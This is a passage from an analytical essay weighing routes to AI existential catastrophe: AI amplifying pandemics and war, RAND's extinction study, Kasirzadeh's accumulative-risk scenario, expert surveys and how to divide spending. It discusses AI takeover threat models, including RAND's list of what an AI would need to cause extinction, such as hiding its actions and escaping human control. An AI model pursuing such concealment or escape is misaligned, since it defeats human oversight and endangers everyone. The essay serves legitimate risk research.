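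Even a large increase in the chance of nuclear war might add little to existential risk. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, so doubling it would add a tenth of a percentage point. Doubling his figure for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 30, would add more than three points. These rough guesses suggest that AI could add more to existential risk by amplifying the danger from engineered pandemics than the danger from nuclear war, though the nuclear figure leaves out the ways a great-power war could worsen other dangers.

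### Pandemics and catastrophic tools

The general case for worrying about AI and pandemics is that AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. This "catastrophic tools" argument applies even to AI that does exactly what its users ask. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets it out in more detail.

AI could also speed up defences by helping scientists detect an outbreak and design a vaccine. But somebody would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it, and AI may not speed up those steps as much as it speeds up pathogen design.

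AI Impacts also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require AI to favour attackers in the laboratory. Large projects have always needed many people, which makes mass murder hard to organise, because most people would refuse to help and some would try to stop it. If AI can do the work of those people, a small group could attempt what used to require a large organisation. This seems right, but as AI Impacts acknowledges, the argument doesn't show how strong the effect is.

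In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

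A fivefold increase is alarming, but 100,000 deaths is far from an existential catastrophe, and the forecast doesn't show how the risk of the worst pandemics would change. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the yearly risk down to 0.4%. By their estimates, these fairly ordinary precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

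AI could also make an outbreak harder to contain. Quarantines and vaccination campaigns need public trust, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about COVID-19 that circulated on social media, where recommendation algorithms help decide what people see.

### What extinction would require

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes leading a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team hypothesised that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

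Nuclear weapons seem insufficient to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Pathogens seem a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps be deadlier, but the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

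Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. RAND also couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens.

In all three cases AI would need four things:

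- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone

This describes AI as a direct cause, with a pathogen or a gas as its weapon. A human group assisted by AI could supply the objective itself, but it would still have to hunt down the last survivors. RAND's work is therefore a good corrective to careless claims about extinction by either route. It is much less informative about existential risk as a whole, which includes collapses and dystopias that people survive. RAND warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

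The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that taking power requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later. This is a reasonable objection to using RAND's study as reassurance about takeover, but it isn't evidence that an AI-assisted war or pandemic would be more likely to cause extinction if no takeover followed.

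### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers what could happen if several of these dangers built up together. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of disturbance** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
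| **Pattern of spread** | Reaches almost every part of society quickly | Moves through particular clusters of connected institutions |
| **Course of the catastrophe** | Accelerates in one direction from the start | Disruptions interact and build up until society can no longer correct itself |

Her example of the accumulative route is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake material has become so common and convincing that people struggle to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into rival American and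 Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt essential services and crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow, and order is harder to restore because, after years of disinformation, people no longer trust those in charge. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

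Most of these steps are plausible on their own. The weakest is the last, which requires a terrible crisis to become permanent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But a failure can spread everywhere without being permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country and the world still recovered, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and research.

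A better version of her reply is that when earlier societies collapsed, others carried on, but a global collapse might leave nobody outside to help. Even so, survivors would have libraries, tools and a great deal of time. The damage would be permanent only if something kept stopping them from rebuilding, such as a lasting tyranny, a ruined environment or a series of further disasters, and the scenario doesn't establish any of these.

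Another objection is that a theory with so many interacting parts is too complicated to use. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is complicated, and that researchers could simulate these interactions and watch for signs that society is approaching a dangerous threshold. This is sensible, but she doesn't specify where the thresholds lie or which warning signs to trust. Her model also allows for temporary recoveries, so a society that copes well with one shock doesn't refute it. Without more specific predictions, it would be hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one going through a few bad years.

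A software emergency in October 2026 was a small test of resilience. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

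This shared weakness could have caused widespread trouble, but in those first days it didn't. AI helped the defenders find the flaws. The emergency was also a much easier test than Kasirzadeh's scenario, since the electricity stayed on and the repair was a software update. If emergencies like this one take longer and longer to contain over the coming years, that would be evidence that resilience is wearing away, as her hypothesis predicts. If they keep ending with this little disruption, that would count against the hypothesis.

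## How experts weigh the two routes and what follows for priorities

Most surveys ask experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. Well-known personal estimates don't specify this either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that figure combines failures of the AI itself with failures by people, organisations and states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same figure to argue that misaligned AI is a serious threat, although misaligned AI accounts for only part of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to determine such odds.

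### The 2021 survey

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about the routes to existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other".

On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligent system taking over, 18% to Christiano's story about AI that pursues measurable goals, and 16% to his story about influence-seeking systems. War and misuse together got 26%, and other scenarios got 25%. Some of the "other" answers were variations on the three takeover stories, so the total share for takeover was probably a little over half.

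The respondents behind these averages disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey also defined catastrophes "due to AI" very broadly, as any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes cases where AI was only a risk factor, as long as the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without it. It even includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers meant to include such cases but admitted that their instructions hadn't made this clear, so it is hard to know what the 26% for war and misuse covers.

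### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, but only about 30% if progress is slow.

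This doesn't show how much of the AI share would come from takeover. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial by themselves. Two experts could therefore expect the same AI-assisted pandemic but count it differently. The threshold also leaves out a takeover that kills few people, and includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

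AI researchers in general seem less worried about extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not the main answer. But people answer an open question like this with what comes to mind first, and someone could give extinction a 5% chance while worrying more about misinformation.

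Experts may disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps that Field found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of doom, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. The first camp would presumably expect most of the remaining danger to come from the tool's users.

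### The 12% estimate

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, estimates the probability of catastrophe by each route. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any paid mental work as well as a human professional, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, it gives a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance through all other AGI-related causes, or about 12% in total.

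The calculation starts with two estimates from forecasters on the website Metaculus. They gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The essay divides this by 65%, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

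The essay splits the 26% using a tree of scenarios that branches on how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each combination, the essay gives guesses for how many catastrophes would involve loss of control and how many would be unrecoverable.

| | Loss of control | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
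| Probability of a catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Proportion that would be unrecoverable | about 63% | about 35% |
| Probability of an existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The two routes come out almost equal because catastrophes without loss of control are more common in the model but less often permanent. The 6.0% depends heavily on the 35% in the third row, and would fall to 1.7% if only a tenth of these catastrophes were permanent. The 35% partly reflects a belief that losing 95% of the population would end civilisation, because survivors would lack fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery.

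The essay's breakdown of the 26% total also doesn't match how the total was forecast. The Metaculus forecasts treated nuclear war and biological catastrophe as separate causes from AI. Forecasters would probably have counted many AI-assisted wars and pandemics under those headings, so the 26% may leave out much of the risk that the essay counts as part of it.

Finally, the essay's "everything else" category doesn't match amplification. The essay counts accidental escalation by automated military systems as loss of control, although AI would be amplifying the risk of war. Under "everything else", it includes lasting totalitarianism and competition that erodes human values until people can't steer the future. The latter is close to gradual disempowerment. The even split is therefore weak evidence about the relative size of the two routes, though it is a fair reason not to assume that only takeover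 matters.

### Dividing resources between risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes using estimates like these to divide the world's spending among risks in proportion to each one's share of total risk. This rule applies when the risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same effort reduces each by the same proportion, or when nobody knows which is more tractable.

Diminishing returns make this plausible. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of its original size, whichever risk it is. If p is the size of a risk and x is what the world already spends on it, the benefit of a little more spending is proportional to

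p ÷ x

The world gets the most for its money when spending on each risk is proportional to the size of that risk, because otherwise it could gain by moving money from one risk to another.

For risks of 5.7% and 6.0%, the rule gives almost equal budgets. But it applies to the world's total spending, so a single donor should consider what others already fund and give to whichever is underfunded. If governments already spend heavily on biosecurity for other reasons, putting all of a new donation into preventing takeover could be justified even though the risks are about equal.

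Critics of Ord's book object that he calls tractability important but barely tries to estimate it, and that his source for the rule states it only as a conjecture. They suspect that risks from AI are harder to reduce than biological ones. Scientists understand pathogens fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If spending reduced one of two equal risks twice as effectively as the other, the same reasoning would give that risk two-thirds of the budget.

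The biology and biosecurity experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought that safeguards on AI models and DNA orders could remove most of the epidemic risk that AI adds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts for the probability of catastrophes over the next five years, both with no new precautions and with "pragmatic" ones.

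| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts expected precautions to reduce misalignment risk by a slightly larger proportion than the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, which is weak evidence against the view that alignment is the less tractable problem. They were most optimistic about reducing the risk from competition between developers or states.

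But these figures can't settle how to divide a budget. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions in detail, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The researchers also warn that large reductions may partly reflect high starting points, a problem that comparing proportions reduces but doesn't remove. And "dangerous capabilities", the largest risk in the table, covers both misuse and misalignment, so it doesn't belong to either route.

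### Which technology should come first

Priorities also depend on timing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. The longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, for example, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes with a transition, such as building the first superintelligent AI, and depends more on how carefully people make the transition than on how long they take.

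This helps in weighing the risks of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a background existential risk of 0.1% a year. Waiting 20 years to build superintelligence then exposes humanity to about a 2% background risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the transition safer by more than two percentage points. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the background risk to be low compared with the step risk from AI, and therefore thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. According to the notes, people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, because advanced AI might save some of them from dying.

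Kenzi Amodei questions the low background risk in the same notes. There are around 10²² visible stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading between them, so something seems to stop life from getting that far. A hostile superintelligence that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did the same. So if the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is more likely to come before AI. This is only a weak reason to take other dangers more seriously, because life may be extremely unlikely to begin, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its planet.

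Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive affects the total existential risk. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, it could help to remove the dangers from later technologies, such as advanced bioweapons. If those technologies arrive first, humanity has to survive both them and the later transition to superintelligence. For example, if they carry a 5% existential risk and superintelligence carries 10%, the total risk is 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) when superintelligence comes second. The total is only 10% when superintelligence comes first and removes the other dangers.

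Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence first is weaker if AI makes war and pandemics more likely before anyone builds it. People would then face some of the other dangers early, without a superintelligence to protect them. If that adds a 3% risk, the total risk of building superintelligence first rises to 12.7%, which removes most of its advantage. If haste also raises the risk of the transition itself from 10% to 13%, the total is 15.6%, and building superintelligence first becomes the more dangerous order. This assumes that a world which had already survived the other technologies would have defences that stop AI from making those technologies much more dangerous. Without such defences, AI would add to the risk in either order, and Bostrom's argument would be weakened less.

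Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to think that hurrying to build superintelligence would make war more likely. A race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win a war. And if superintelligence could let one country dominate all the others, its rivals would have a reason to act before it succeeds. This complicates the case for building superintelligence first, because the power that would let it remove other dangers would also frighten rivals. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also reduce conflict, for instance by helping states monitor arms agreements.

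### What each route calls for

Preventing a sudden takeover means acting early, because people may get no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. Alignment researchers try to make powerful AI systems safe, while limits on development are meant to stop companies from building such systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests halting development when, for example, models come close to dangerous levels of automated AI research.

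Many of the best measures against dangers that AI amplifies don't involve AI. The 2023 contest essay recommends strengthening the international rules on biological weapons and moving away from launching nuclear weapons on warning, which would give leaders more time to decide. These measures would help even if a false alarm or a pathogen had nothing to do with AI, so people can support them while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. One commenter on the essay argued that ordinary biosecurity, such as early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production, would also work against a pathogen designed with AI. That seems right for an attack by a small group, but much less so for a superintelligent opponent that could plan around the defences.

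Preventing gradual disempowerment calls for protecting people's influence over institutions that no longer depend on their work. This could mean keeping humans in charge of courts and police, or spreading the ownership of AI widely. A vaccine stockpile would not help, and alignment research might not be enough if aligned systems serve only their owners.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh proposes combining two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks she wants central control similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict development protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. This division is sensible because a single inspectorate for advanced AI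 would probably miss a slow loss of trust in the news or the courts. She also wants researchers to give equal attention to both kinds of risk, which is harder to justify. Ord's rule would support equal attention only if the risks were about the same size, and she shows that the accumulative route is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

Some measures help with several routes. Saeri and colleagues point out that precautions applied to a model itself can reduce many risks at once, because a single model could assist with cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation. Securing a model against theft keeps it from terrorists and from rival developers who might be less careful with it. Screening DNA orders could stop an escaped AI or a cult from obtaining the DNA for a dangerous pathogen. Easing the rivalry between the United States and China would also help, because an arms race increases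 both kinds of danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges each strategy for AI development against loss of control, misuse and war together. This is useful because it makes it harder to miss when a plan reduces one risk by increasing another.

Centralising AI development could reduce some risks and increase others. If only one project could build the most advanced systems, fewer people could misuse them, and the project could slow down without worrying about competitors. But whoever controlled it might become powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and rival countries might see it as a threat. Central oversight of several developers avoids some of these dangers, because inspectors can enforce limits without owning the systems. However, an inspectorate able to stop a government's own AI project would itself need a great deal of power.

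### Priorities in 2026

Some people who work on existential risk want to shift resources towards what humans might do with AI that obeys them. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about how its resources should change. Forty-three wanted more effort on preventing AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

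The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that attendees thought misaligned AI was the smaller risk. Someone could consider it the largest risk but also the best funded. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended reading that promoted the human-takeover agenda. When attendees chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States all ranked higher.

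*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists five concerns: AI with its own goals, small groups seizing power, easier access to bioweapons, the welfare of digital beings and conflict between great powers. It argues that very rapid change would make all of these more likely and harder to handle, so slowing the change could help with both routes. It estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI, while the environmental charity Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000.

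*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among its priorities measuring how capable AI systems are of undermining human control and how often they try. It acknowledges that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others consider it likely.

The US government talks mostly about winning. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, and his administration has promised to dismantle regulatory barriers it considers unnecessary. But it has also intervened on security grounds. On June 12, 2026, it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both models returned on July 1, Lawfare reported. Shortly before the suspension, the median expert in the institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States,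 Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could still avoid provoking a race.
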